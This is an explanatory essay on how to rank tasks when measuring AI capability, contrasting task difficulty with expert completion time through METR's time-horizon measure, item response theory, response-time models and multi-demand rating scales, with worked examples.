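# Task Difficulty and Task Length in Measuring AI Capability

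## Hard tasks, long tasks and the time horizon

Evaluators find out what an AI system can do by giving it tasks and recording which ones it completes. To judge capability from the results, they have to rank the tasks. They can rank them by difficulty, meaning how unlikely a stated group of people or models is to succeed; by length, meaning the working time that a person with the relevant expertise needs; or by the number of separate actions each task takes. The three rankings often agree. For example, preparing a company's annual accounts takes longer and involves more steps than filling in a petty-cash sheet, and more people fail at it. When the rankings disagree, the same AI system can look very capable on one and poor on another.

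David Rein is a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in late September 2025 and released in January 2026, he described how unevenly AI models performed. They could answer questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few people can do, and had come close to the highest scores that could be measured on GPQA, a set of roughly doctoral-level science questions he had worked on. Yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. "They're geniuses in some sense, but they're kind of idiots still," he said. His colleagues had noticed the same thing six months earlier. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced their results, gave remote executive assistance as an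 example of fairly low-skill computer work that AI agents could not handle reliably. They suspected that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than finding the knowledge for any single one.

Some of this is out of date. In 2025, Rein was already unsure whether the best models still failed at booking a flight, and they succeeded about half the time on software tasks that took a person roughly two hours. By April 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was 12 hours, though Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives second-hand evidence,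 from an account in The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but fall short of people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer. Ramez Naam goes further in a critical essay from the same month, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reads data from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that models manage far shorter pieces of real work than the benchmark figures suggest. So the puzzle seems to remain, but now for longer and less tidy work.

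### Three ways to order tasks

A task can be difficult, take a long time or involve many steps without having the other two properties. Naming a wild mushroom is difficult for the general public, and most adults would get it wrong, but a mycologist does it in seconds and in one step. Minding a sleeping baby for three hours is long, and all of it counts as working time because the sitter cannot leave. But nearly any adult can do it, and there is almost nothing to do if the baby stays asleep. Typing a forty-word text message takes about two hundred taps, but it takes only about a minute and hardly anyone fails.

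Each of these judgments depends on a choice. The mushroom task is hard for adults in general but easy for mycologists, so a claim about difficulty means little without a stated population (testing theory has statistical definitions that make this precise). Sending the text message takes two hundred actions if each tap counts as one, but only one if the unit is "send a message". Measuring expert time also requires deciding who counts as an expert.

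Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, gave a good example of two tasks that take similar time but differ in difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and a great many people can do it. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for those who can do it, but far fewer people can. A scale of expert time would rate the two tasks about the same, and Filan worried that this hides a real difference. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out the expertise a task presupposes, because other benchmarks already track it. He hoped the resulting measure would come closer to agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a sequence of dependent decisions, adjusting to what happens on the way. He offered the number of required actions as an intuition for the same thing, but called it "very problematic and mushy" to pin down.

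### Benchmarks and the search for one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators run a system on all the tasks and report the share it completes. Scores are typically low when a benchmark is new and rise as developers improve their models, until they reach 100%, or a somewhat lower ceiling if some questions contain errors. The benchmark is then saturated, and a better model can no longer score noticeably higher. Most benchmarks cover one domain or a narrow range of difficulty, as Rein told AXRP, so each is informative only for a limited stretch of progress.

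Benchmark design adds to the trouble. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's measure, note that benchmark designers often select tasks because current models fail them. The questions in HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, were filtered against the best language models of the day. This selection makes models start near the bottom and biases comparisons with human scores on the same questions against the models.

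This makes progress hard to follow over many years, because each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty and the benchmarks share no scale. GPT-2, from 2019, fails every task that would challenge a model from 2025, and the later model gets nearly everything right on the tests that suited GPT-2. Before METR's paper, people who wanted to compare the two had to judge informally how much harder the newer benchmarks were, and they disagreed. Rein said that he and his colleagues wanted "a Y-axis". The time an expert takes is a candidate because it applies to almost any task, from picking the right file in a list to a day of engineering, and because people already know what an hour is.

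Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that a good axis for AI capability exists. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but Lewis argues that no measure of AI has a unit of capability that is similarly constant. The objection also applies to hours. METR plots its results on a logarithmic scale, where going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty, but nothing about hours shows that the two improvements are equal. Expert time does provide a way to place very weak and very strong models on one line.

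To put an upper bound on the best model's capability, evaluators need tasks that it still fails, and even a suite of long tasks can run short of them. This shortage is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. In March, METR (2026) acknowledged that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of its tasks.

### From "t-AGI" to METR's measure

The idea of a horizon goes back to at least 2020, when Joseph Carlsmith published a report on the computing power of the human brain and Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report on AI timelines. Kwa and colleagues credit the two with the "bio-anchors" framework, which uses the horizon as an input to a forecast. The framework relates the computation used to train a model to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks the model would need to perform to transform society.

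*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes replacing the single threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a scale based on how long human experts get for a task. A system is a "t-AGI" if it outdoes most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects or spotting ungrammatical sentences. A one-minute AGI would also have to beat them at answering questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI at taking exams, writing short articles and running online errands. A one-month AGI would have to beat them at founding a startup or writing a new operating system. Ngo chose experts over laypeople because most people have so little experience of coding or chess that "better than most humans" hardly means anything there. He judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to one-minute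 AGI and a couple of years away from one-hour AGI.

He expected time to matter because staying coherent over a long stretch is hard even for humans, and because training on long tasks takes more computation and calendar time. Also, the longer a language model works, the further it drifts from the situations in its training data.

One commenter objected that what the human does with the month matters a great deal. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar, a laser-based sensor, might each take a month. The commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon but thought language models would need new algorithms to do the lidar work. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he predicted that the gaps would be smaller than someone without the framework would expect. t-AGI is therefore an empirical bet on how much of the variation in AI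 success is explained by the time a task takes a human. In the same discussion, Ngo guessed that t would increase tenfold every eighteen months, or double about every five and a half months, and called the guess "very haphazard".

### The 50% time horizon

METR's paper, first posted in March 2025, turned this idea into a measurement called the 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which a curve fitted to an AI system's results predicts a 50% chance of success.

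Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their examples give a feel for the range:

| Expert time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, inferring the rules from examples |
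| 8 hours | Rewrite a trading simulator to run much faster on a graphics processor |

Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the team generally took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the team marked every run as a success or a failure. For each agent they fitted

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

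Here t is the expert time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero whatever the value of β, and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon.

An agent with h = 2 hours, β = 1 and natural logarithms has a 0.5 chance of completing a 2-hour task. Its chance on an 8-hour task is σ(log 2 − log 8) ≈ σ(−1.39) ≈ 0.2. Its chance on a half-hour task is 0.8, so its 80% horizon is half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. With a steeper curve (β = 2), the agent would complete an 8-hour task about 6% of the time and a half-hour task about 94% of the time. The gentler slope of β = 1 is closer to what Kwa and colleagues found, since 80% horizons in their data were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

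The equation comes from item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from their right and wrong answers. METR instead fixes a task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of expert time, and estimates only h and β from the agent's results. The formula therefore assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, and only its fit to actual runs can show how far that is true.

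On these tasks, GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds, while o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. The leading models' horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, which is a little slower than Ngo's haphazard guess.

The 50% success rate reflects a mixture of tasks that an agent consistently completes or fails and tasks on which its results vary between attempts, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of the organisation's current estimates. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

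The time horizon is measured in hours of human work. A more common mistake is to read it as the length of time an AI system can work unattended. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than a person, partly because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking fewer things up. Running an agent for longer or giving it a long queue of work does not lengthen its horizon. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. The long tasks METR has in mind resemble debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

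A time horizon also depends on the kind of task used to measure it, which is relevant to the puzzle about errands. Olympiad contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while most people book a flight in minutes. If difficulty depended only on expert time, a model that solves these problems should easily book a flight. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR attributes this partly to poor perception. Models may therefore have failed at some simple errands more because they misread the page than because the errands took many steps.

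## What task difficulty means

If an AI model fails an online errand because it misreads the web page, the errand is difficult for that model but easy for most adults. Evaluators still need to label tasks as easy or hard, often before anyone has tried them. They have several ways to do this, each of which measures difficulty for a particular population, though evaluators don't always say which one.

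### Judging a task in advance

The easiest way to judge a task's difficulty is to ask an expert. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that AI agents perform through a command line, and the rubric for its third version bases difficulty on what a human expert finds hard. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, calls this a reasonable starting point. But he has reviewed submissions since August 2025 and has seen the method both overestimate and underestimate how hard tasks are for AI. Models can cross-reference a million lines of log files in seconds, which would take a person days. Interactive text programs, which people find straightforward, can stop an agent. For example, GPT-5 would open the text editor nano to change a file and then get stuck inside it. Bercovich recommends running each task on capable models and reading the failures, which in his experience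 often proves the task author's guess wrong.

He also thinks real difficulty is conceptual, meaning that it depends on whether the agent can find an approach. If an agent fails a task because it wrote a dollar sign where the checker expected a bare number, he calls the difficulty "clerical". Nor does he think that adding more of the same work improves a task. This is a sensible policy for choosing benchmark tasks, but it is a judgment about what is worth measuring. If difficulty means how unlikely a population is to succeed, a fiddly output format does make a task more difficult.

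Years of education seem a more objective measure of difficulty than an expert's opinion. Terminal-Bench's rubric generally rejects tasks that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days, a rule that mixes schooling with time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) uses schooling more strictly, to rate how much knowledge a test question requires. People typically acquire level 1 knowledge in elementary school, level 2 in middle school, level 3 in high school, level 4 in an undergraduate degree and level 5 or above in graduate study. In the formal sciences, basic arithmetic is at level 1, the fundamental theorem of calculus at level 4 and homological algebra at level 5.

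This ordering carries over to AI to some extent. When Zhou and colleagues tested Meta's language model Llama-3.1-405B, its success rate fell as questions required more advanced knowledge of natural science. The fitted curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, a little above undergraduate knowledge. But knowledge is only one source of difficulty, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning out of these scales. The hardest Olympiad problems require only school mathematics, yet many people with a mathematics degree can't solve them, and a graduate student of Sanskrit can easily name the major schools of Sanskrit poetics, a level 5 topic.

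### Counting who succeeds

Evaluators can avoid guessing by giving the task to a group and recording the share who succeed. The result depends on the group. Perhaps one adult in fifty could solve Filan's differential equation, compared with nine in ten engineering students. Some benchmark designers have made use of such differences between groups. One example is GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with the help of software tools. Hartmann and Koller (2024) report in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* that GAIA's designers wanted tasks that would be easy for non-experts but difficult for the best agents of the time.

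Evaluators can also measure a task's difficulty by the share of AI models, instead of people, that solve it. That share depends on which models they count, and the set of available models changes every month. Suppose three out of ten models solve a task. If developers then release ten more models that all solve it, the success rate rises from 30% to 65%, and the task looks much easier even though it hasn't changed.

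Evaluators rarely run every model on every task, which makes this worse. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from METR's tasks and several other benchmarks, and had outcomes for only 51% of the possible model-task pairs. If only the strongest models have attempted a task, its raw success rate makes it look easier than it is. To correct for this, an evaluator has to know how strong each model is, but a model's strength is judged by the tasks it has solved. Item response theory (IRT) therefore estimates task difficulty and model strength together.

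### Item response theory, step by step

The version of IRT that Liu and colleagues use has two parameters for each task:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a given test-taker completes the task, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same function as in METR's formula. The parameter a, called discrimination, sets how sharply P rises with ability. When θ equals b, the bracket is zero and P is 0.5, so b is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, traces the 50% threshold to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1937 defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they would have a 50% chance of success with unlimited time.

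Here are the probabilities for three AI models on two invented tasks:

| Ability of the AI model | Task A (a = 0.5, b = 0) | Task B (a = 2, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| θ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| θ = 3 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

For the strongest model on Task B, the calculation is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, and σ(4) is about 0.98. Task B has the higher b and is harder for the two weaker models, but the strongest model is more likely to fail Task A. Task A might have vague instructions that sometimes make even good models fail, and Task B might be routine for any model that has mastered the right method. So even in IRT, b alone doesn't give one order of difficulty that holds for every model, unless all tasks have the same discrimination, as the simpler Rasch model assumes.

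The evaluator estimates a, b and θ from a grid of successes and failures by searching for the values that make the whole grid most probable. For example, if the model with θ = 1 completed Task A and failed Task B, the values in the table give that pair of results a probability of 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31. The software multiplies the probabilities for every cell in the grid and adjusts the parameters to raise the product. A model that solves tasks that most other models fail gets a high θ, and a task that only high-θ models solve gets a high b.

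The method cannot estimate b for a task that no model solves. Raising b always makes universal failure more probable, so the results imply only that b is large. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the tasks that every model failed when they analysed Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges.

### Why b has no natural unit

Adding 10 to every θ and every b doesn't change the differences θ − b, so the probabilities stay the same. Doubling every θ and b and halving every a also leaves the probabilities the same. The strongest model then has θ = 6, Task B has b = 2 and a = 1, and the product is 1 × (6 − 2) = 4, as before. All these sets of numbers fit any record of successes and failures equally well, so researchers have to choose a zero and a unit.

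Researchers commonly set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of 2 then means that a test-taker two standard deviations above the average has an even chance of succeeding. But the average depends on which group took the test. Zhou and colleagues consider this tolerable for human test-takers, because large samples of people are stable over time, but a serious defect for AI, because the results can shift whenever researchers add new language models to the pool.

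METR's formula replaces b with the logarithm of expert time, so the unit of its scale doesn't depend on which models are tested. Releasing a new model doesn't change the scores of older ones, and a task that every model fails still has a definite place on the scale.

METR's formula is less flexible than IRT as a result. If every model failed a five-minute task, IRT would give the task a high b, but METR's formula would still treat it as easy and the failures as surprising. The slope also belongs to the task in IRT and to the AI model in METR's formula, so two tasks can never switch order in METR's curves as Tasks A and B do in the table. This restriction may matter little on average, since Liu and colleagues found that b rises roughly in step with the logarithm of expert time.

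### Difficulty and time intensity in testing theory

Educational testing had to separate difficulty from time once computers began recording how long people spent on each question. Van der Linden (2005) proposed a joint model of right answers and response times in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, a report for the Law School Admission Council. *Psychometrika* published the paper under the same title (van der Linden, 2007). In this model, every test item has a difficulty and a separate time intensity, which is the amount of work it demands. Every person has an ability and a separate speed. An item response theory (IRT) formula predicts whether the person answers correctly, and a second equation predicts how long they take.

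Van der Linden derives that second equation from the ordinary notion of speed. A runner's speed is distance divided by time, and a test-taker's speed is the amount of labour in an item divided by the time spent on it. Time is therefore labour divided by speed, and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln tᵢⱼ = βᵢ − τⱼ

Here t is the response time, β is the time intensity of item i and τ is the speed of person j. (This β is unrelated to the slope in METR's formula.) Because a person's response time varies between attempts, the full model adds a random error to the right-hand side, and the spread of that error can differ between items.

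If researchers set the average speed to zero, β is the expected log time for someone who works at average speed. For an item that typically takes such a person 60 seconds, β is ln 60, or about 4.09. Someone who works one and a half times as fast has τ = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. That person's expected log time is β − τ, or about 3.69, which corresponds to 40 seconds. Time intensity still depends on the population used to set the average speed, but it has a natural unit because time is measured in seconds.

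Van der Linden illustrates the distinction with two sums, 375 + 229 and 375 + 229 + 58 + 79. The second takes longer because it has more operations, but he expects it to be hardly any more difficult. A person who can add three-digit numbers will have little trouble adding the extra two-digit ones. If one person takes 9 seconds on the first sum and another takes 13 seconds on the second, the second person may well be the faster worker.

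Other researchers had combined time and difficulty in a single formula. In a model that Roskam published in 1987, the probability of success is σ(θ + ln t − b), where t is the time spent on the item. Each doubling of the time makes up for 0.69 units of difficulty, so anyone who spends long enough on an item will almost certainly succeed. This is hard to believe when someone who has never learned calculus faces a differential equation. Wang and Hanson's 2005 model avoids the problem because extra time raises the probability of success only up to the level an ordinary IRT formula would predict. Van der Linden objects that the trade-off between speed and accuracy happens within one person, who can hurry and make more mistakes or slow down and make fewer. It doesn't follow that time can compensate for difficulty across different items.

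Because the joint model estimates the quantities separately, researchers can check how closely they go together. Van der Linden reports these correlations from four tests:

| Test | Difficulty and time intensity (across items) | Ability and speed (across people) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, US armed forces aptitude battery | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| US accountancy exam (Uniform CPA) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.51 | 0.25 |
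| Quantitative section of the GMAT, for business school | −0.33 | −0.25 |

Harder items usually take more time, but the relationship is loose. Even in the arithmetic test, where it is strongest, time intensity accounts for only about 42% of the variation in difficulty (0.65 squared). In the GMAT section, harder questions tended to need less time. These figures probably understate how well time would track difficulty over a wider range of task lengths. Items in the accountancy exam took about a minute on average, whereas METR's tasks run from seconds to hours, and correlations tend to be weaker when the items in a sample are similar in length. The figures are still good evidence that tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty.

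In the armed forces test, an analyst with only the total times might also have wrongly concluded that able people work slowly. The more able candidates spent longer on the test, even though ability and speed were almost uncorrelated. They took longer because the testing software adapts to the candidate and gave them harder questions, which also took more time.

### Copying a table and solving a puzzle

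Two contrasting tasks illustrate the difference between difficulty and length. The first is to copy 400 numbers from a printed table into a spreadsheet, with a few errors allowed. At three seconds per number, this takes 20 minutes.

The second task is to find the key step of a short proof. The problem is to prove that 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cannot cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. The key step is to think about the colours of the squares, and almost no work remains after that. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so the numbers of black and white squares left are unequal.

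Suppose, purely for illustration, that the population is adults who have never seen the puzzle. Let the table have difficulty −3 and the proof difficulty 2, with a = 1 for both, and suppose the average person spends one minute on the proof before answering, rightly or wrongly. The two equations then predict:

| Test-taker | Copying the table | Finding the key step |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability and speed | 95%, 20 minutes | 12%, 1 minute |
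| Higher ability (θ = 2), average speed | 99%, 20 minutes | 50%, 1 minute |
| Average ability, double speed | 95%, 10 minutes | 12%, 30 seconds |

More ability raises the chance of success but doesn't change how long the tasks take, while more speed only shortens the times. The table ranks far above the proof by length but below it by difficulty.

METR's formula uses only a task's length to represent its difficulty. If experts needed 20 minutes to copy the table and 1 minute to find the key step, the formula would predict that an agent with a horizon of 10 minutes and a slope of 1 had a 33% chance of copying the table and a 91% chance of finding the step. But an agent that copied reliably and lacked mathematical insight would be more likely to copy the table than to find the step.

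Copying the table is easy only because the checker accepts a few errors. If it rejected the whole table for a single wrong number, and the copyist made one error per thousand numbers, the chance of copying all 400 numbers correctly would be 0.999 to the power of 400, or about 67%. Each number would be as easy to copy as before, and the task would be harder only because there are so many of them.

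### Rating several demands separately

Zhou and colleagues call this effect amalgamation. Their example is an exercise of ten simple additions that earns a mark only if all ten answers are correct. It is harder to pass than one addition but requires the same quantitative reasoning. They argue that benchmark designers often make tests harder in this way and that the resulting scores understate what AI models can do.

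To keep such effects apart, they rate every question on 18 demands, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two are Atypicality, meaning how unlikely the question is to have appeared in familiar sources, and Volume. A further scale measures how hard the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on consensus ratings, which correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the demand.

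Testing an AI model then produces a profile of its abilities on the same scales. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They would predict failure, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. The same system should do well on a task with demands (0, 1, 3, 0). A system with abilities (1, 5, 2, 2) should do well on the first task and fail the second. Neither task is harder for both systems, so a single difficulty score would be misleading for one of them.

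The separate abilities also seem to improve for different reasons. In the families of language models that Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained more in logic, quantitative reasoning and abstraction. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press notice *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

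Volume is the scale closest to METR's measure. In the March 2025 version, Zhou and colleagues define it by the time a fully competent, experienced and motivated person would need to read and complete the task without breaks, regardless of its cognitive demands. The person already has the necessary skills and tools, so learning time doesn't count. Level 0 covers tasks that take under a second, and level 1 covers those that take up to a minute. Levels 2, 3 and 4 extend to 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes, and level 5 covers anything longer. Cataloguing 50 books is at level 3, and setting up 25 office computers is at level 4. The main practical difference from METR is that a language model estimates the time by reading the task, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

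The scheme rates the amount of work, which it calls Volume, separately from the cognitive demands. But on the questions Zhou and colleagues collected, Volume was highly correlated with many of the other demands. They caution that these correlations depend on their choice of benchmarks, and a low-Volume question can in principle require a lot of reasoning.

They describe their scales as independent of any population because a model's ability score does not change when other models are added to the comparison. This is an advantage over IRT. But the definitions still rely on human populations, namely the pupils who reach each stage of schooling and the competent worker whose time sets the Volume.

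*Scales++* (2025), a method for choosing small subsets of benchmark questions to save computation, uses the eleven cognitive and five knowledge scales but leaves out Volume and Atypicality. Volume counts bulk work that METR would not count. One of its level 5 examples is checking more than 2,000 simple geography exercises, which by METR's reasoning is a very short task done 2,000 times.

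## The case for measuring how long experts take

METR's time horizon rests on the kind of quantity that *Scales++* leaves out, and ignores most of what *Scales++* keeps, such as the knowledge and reasoning a question demands. Rein gave his reasons in the interview with AXRP. He didn't lay the argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Most benchmarks rank tasks by how few people can do them.
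2. Machines acquire expertise cheaply, so that ranking misses what they lack.
3. Timing only people who have the expertise and who succeed removes most of the expertise from the measurement.
4. What remains is closer to agency.

He held the last premise loosely. METR was "maybe" getting closer to something like agency, he said, and he didn't want to over-claim.

METR also has two other reasons for using time, neither of which depends on agency. Hours are a common unit for very different benchmarks, and people can read a score in hours directly as an amount of human work. Someone could reject all four premises and still prefer hours for these reasons.

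### Whether benchmarks reward rare skills

Rein thinks the standard way to show that one AI system is smarter than another is to show that it can solve problems fewer people can solve. Common tests of the 2010s asked common-sense questions that most people get right, while later ones covered doctoral-level science and Olympiad mathematics. He expects people's difficulty ratings and the share of people who succeed to also depend on the expertise a task requires, so he thinks existing benchmarks already capture what those measures would.

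This is a fair description of the best-known tests, but GAIA and OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, are exceptions. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reported in 2025 that people completed about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%.

Timing experts lets evaluators rank a day's work above a two-minute errand even when nearly everyone can do both. Evaluators can look for what machines lack without timing anyone, by choosing tasks that most people can do, but a benchmark made only of such tasks doesn't give them this ranking. The ranking is a better reason to time experts than the shortage of easy benchmarks.

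### What machines learn cheaply

Rein gives an example from the 1940s, when people known as human computers did calculations for a living. Machines could soon multiply ten-digit numbers very well, but a forecast based on what human computers were paid would have put that a very long time away, because the cost made the task look extremely hard. Rein believes that today's AI systems are likewise far better than one would expect at tasks that take people years of study.

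The example shows that the amount of work a task takes people can be a bad guide to how hard it is for machines. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because long multiplication requires little. Most schoolchildren learn the method, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers mainly takes patience. A careful person might need ten minutes to work out and add up the hundred single-digit products. Ranking tasks by expert time would therefore put this one next to METR's nine-minute bug fix in a molecular simulation, even though a pocket calculator can do the multiplication at once and can't do the bug fix or any of METR's other tasks.

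Chess raises the same problem. Epoch AI cites Tamay Besiroglu's estimate that an analysis like METR's, applied to chess, would have given the machines of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and time. Still, it seems clear that a machine built for one kind of work can complete tasks that take people a long time without being capable of much else. Expert time is informative only when the tasks are varied and no single technique can solve them all.

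Kwa and colleagues found more direct evidence that models of 2023 and 2024 had more knowledge than they could use. They gave three models a handful of real programming issues from METR's own work, and gave some of the same issues to outside contractors. The contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the code. The models knew them but seemed to struggle with the wider context of a real codebase.

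Kwa and colleagues also classified 63 failed runs, 31 by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. They attributed 24 of the failures to abandoning the task too early, 14 to repeating actions that had already failed, 13 to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic, and 10 to poor planning or choice of tools. The other two fell outside these categories. There was no category for missing knowledge, so some failures it caused may have been counted under other labels, but the pattern fits Rein's view.

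Expertise was still a limit for Llama-3.1-405B, which Zhou and colleagues found did worse on questions that required more advanced knowledge. The premise is best read as a claim that a given amount of specialised knowledge is a much smaller obstacle to a language model than to a person.

### Multiplication and differential equations

Rein thinks that timing randomly chosen people would have given METR results of little use, since those people would not normally do these tasks.

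Filan worried that timing only people who can do a task would "compress the difficulty ranges". His two tasks, multiplication and solving a simple differential equation, both take a few short lines for someone who can do them. To multiply 67 by 34, one adds 67 × 4 = 268 and 67 × 30 = 2,010 to get 2,278. Solving the differential equation dy/dx = xy means finding a function y whose rate of change is always x times its own value. The equation is separable, so one can put all the y's on one side and all the x's on the other to get dy/y = x dx. Integrating both sides gives ln|y| = x²/2 + C, so y = Ae^(x²/2), where A is any constant.

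Suppose that each takes two minutes for those who can do it, and that the shares of people who can do them are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | 67 × 34 | dy/dx = xy |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who succeed | 90% | 2% |
| Engineering students who succeed | 99% | 90% |
| Time taken by those who succeed | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

The difference in difficulty is enormous among adults in general and small among engineering students, but the times are the same for both groups. Elsewhere in the interview, Rein objected to success rates because they depend heavily on who attempts the task. Filan suspected that times depend on this just as heavily. Rein doubted it, because a success proves that someone can do the task in a certain time, while a failure may only mean that METR chose the wrong person or that the person got bored.

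The invented figures support Rein, but only because they assume that everyone who succeeds is equally fast. One of his own examples suggests otherwise. He said an experienced data scientist can write a short script to process a data file in a few minutes, while someone more junior might take 15 or 30. Expertise therefore still affects how long the task takes, even after METR has excluded everyone who can't do it. In 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues reviewed, people also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. Timing only successful experts removes the question of whether a person can do the task at all, which is probably the largest part of expertise in Filan's example, but it doesn't remove differences in speed or the time spent recalling information.

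Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. Filan had half expected this, since he had suggested that the equation might be harder only because it requires background knowledge, which a machine could learn. If so, a measure of agency can reasonably rate the two tasks as equal, though something is lost in doing so.

One drawback of measuring expert time is that it doesn't record what a model has learned. A model that progresses from school arithmetic to calculus becomes useful to many people who never learned calculus, but its time horizon may not change. Other benchmarks track this kind of progress, so expert time is only a supplement to them, yet people often quote the time horizon alone as a summary of what AI can do.

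Rare expertise can also be the ability an evaluator most wants to measure. One of METR's cybersecurity tasks is to find two different inputs that produce the same output, called a collision, in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Rein said the task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. The solver has to know which published attacks are relevant and how to adapt them. Anyone assessing the risk of cyberattacks would want to know whether a model has this expertise, even if a specialist could finish the task in a few hours.

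The most serious loss would be of insight.

 

Suppose ten mathematicians try the domino puzzle from the previous section. Three see the trick within a minute, and seven never see it. All ten have the necessary knowledge, so expertise doesn't explain the failures. But if only successes count, the task's measured length is still at most a minute. Counting only successes leaves out every source of difficulty that makes some people fail without slowing those who succeed, and missing expertise is only one of these.

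### What is left after the expertise

An expert's working time includes time spent reading, typing and waiting for programs to run. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, little of which involves agency.

The link Rein draws between expert time and agency depends partly on which tasks METR chooses. Copying 400 numbers takes 20 minutes and needs almost no agency, but METR would exclude it from its long tasks because several people could split the numbers between them. The same rule wouldn't exclude minding a sleeping baby for three hours, which involves hardly any decisions but can't be finished sooner by adding sitters. Software tasks are seldom like this, so expert time may be a better guide to agency in METR's collection than in human work generally.

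*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critical essay from 2025, argues that a measure of agency ought to help describe how humans differ, since humans are the only decent agents we know of. Its author can't see how a "time horizon" would describe what was unusual about Isaac Newton or James Watt. A commenter replied that AI systems may have different bottlenecks from people. Working memory explains much of the variation in human intelligence, for example, but might explain very little among aliens who all had vastly more of it. This reply seems right, and it means that failing to describe Newton doesn't refute the measure. But it gives no positive reason to connect expert time with agency.

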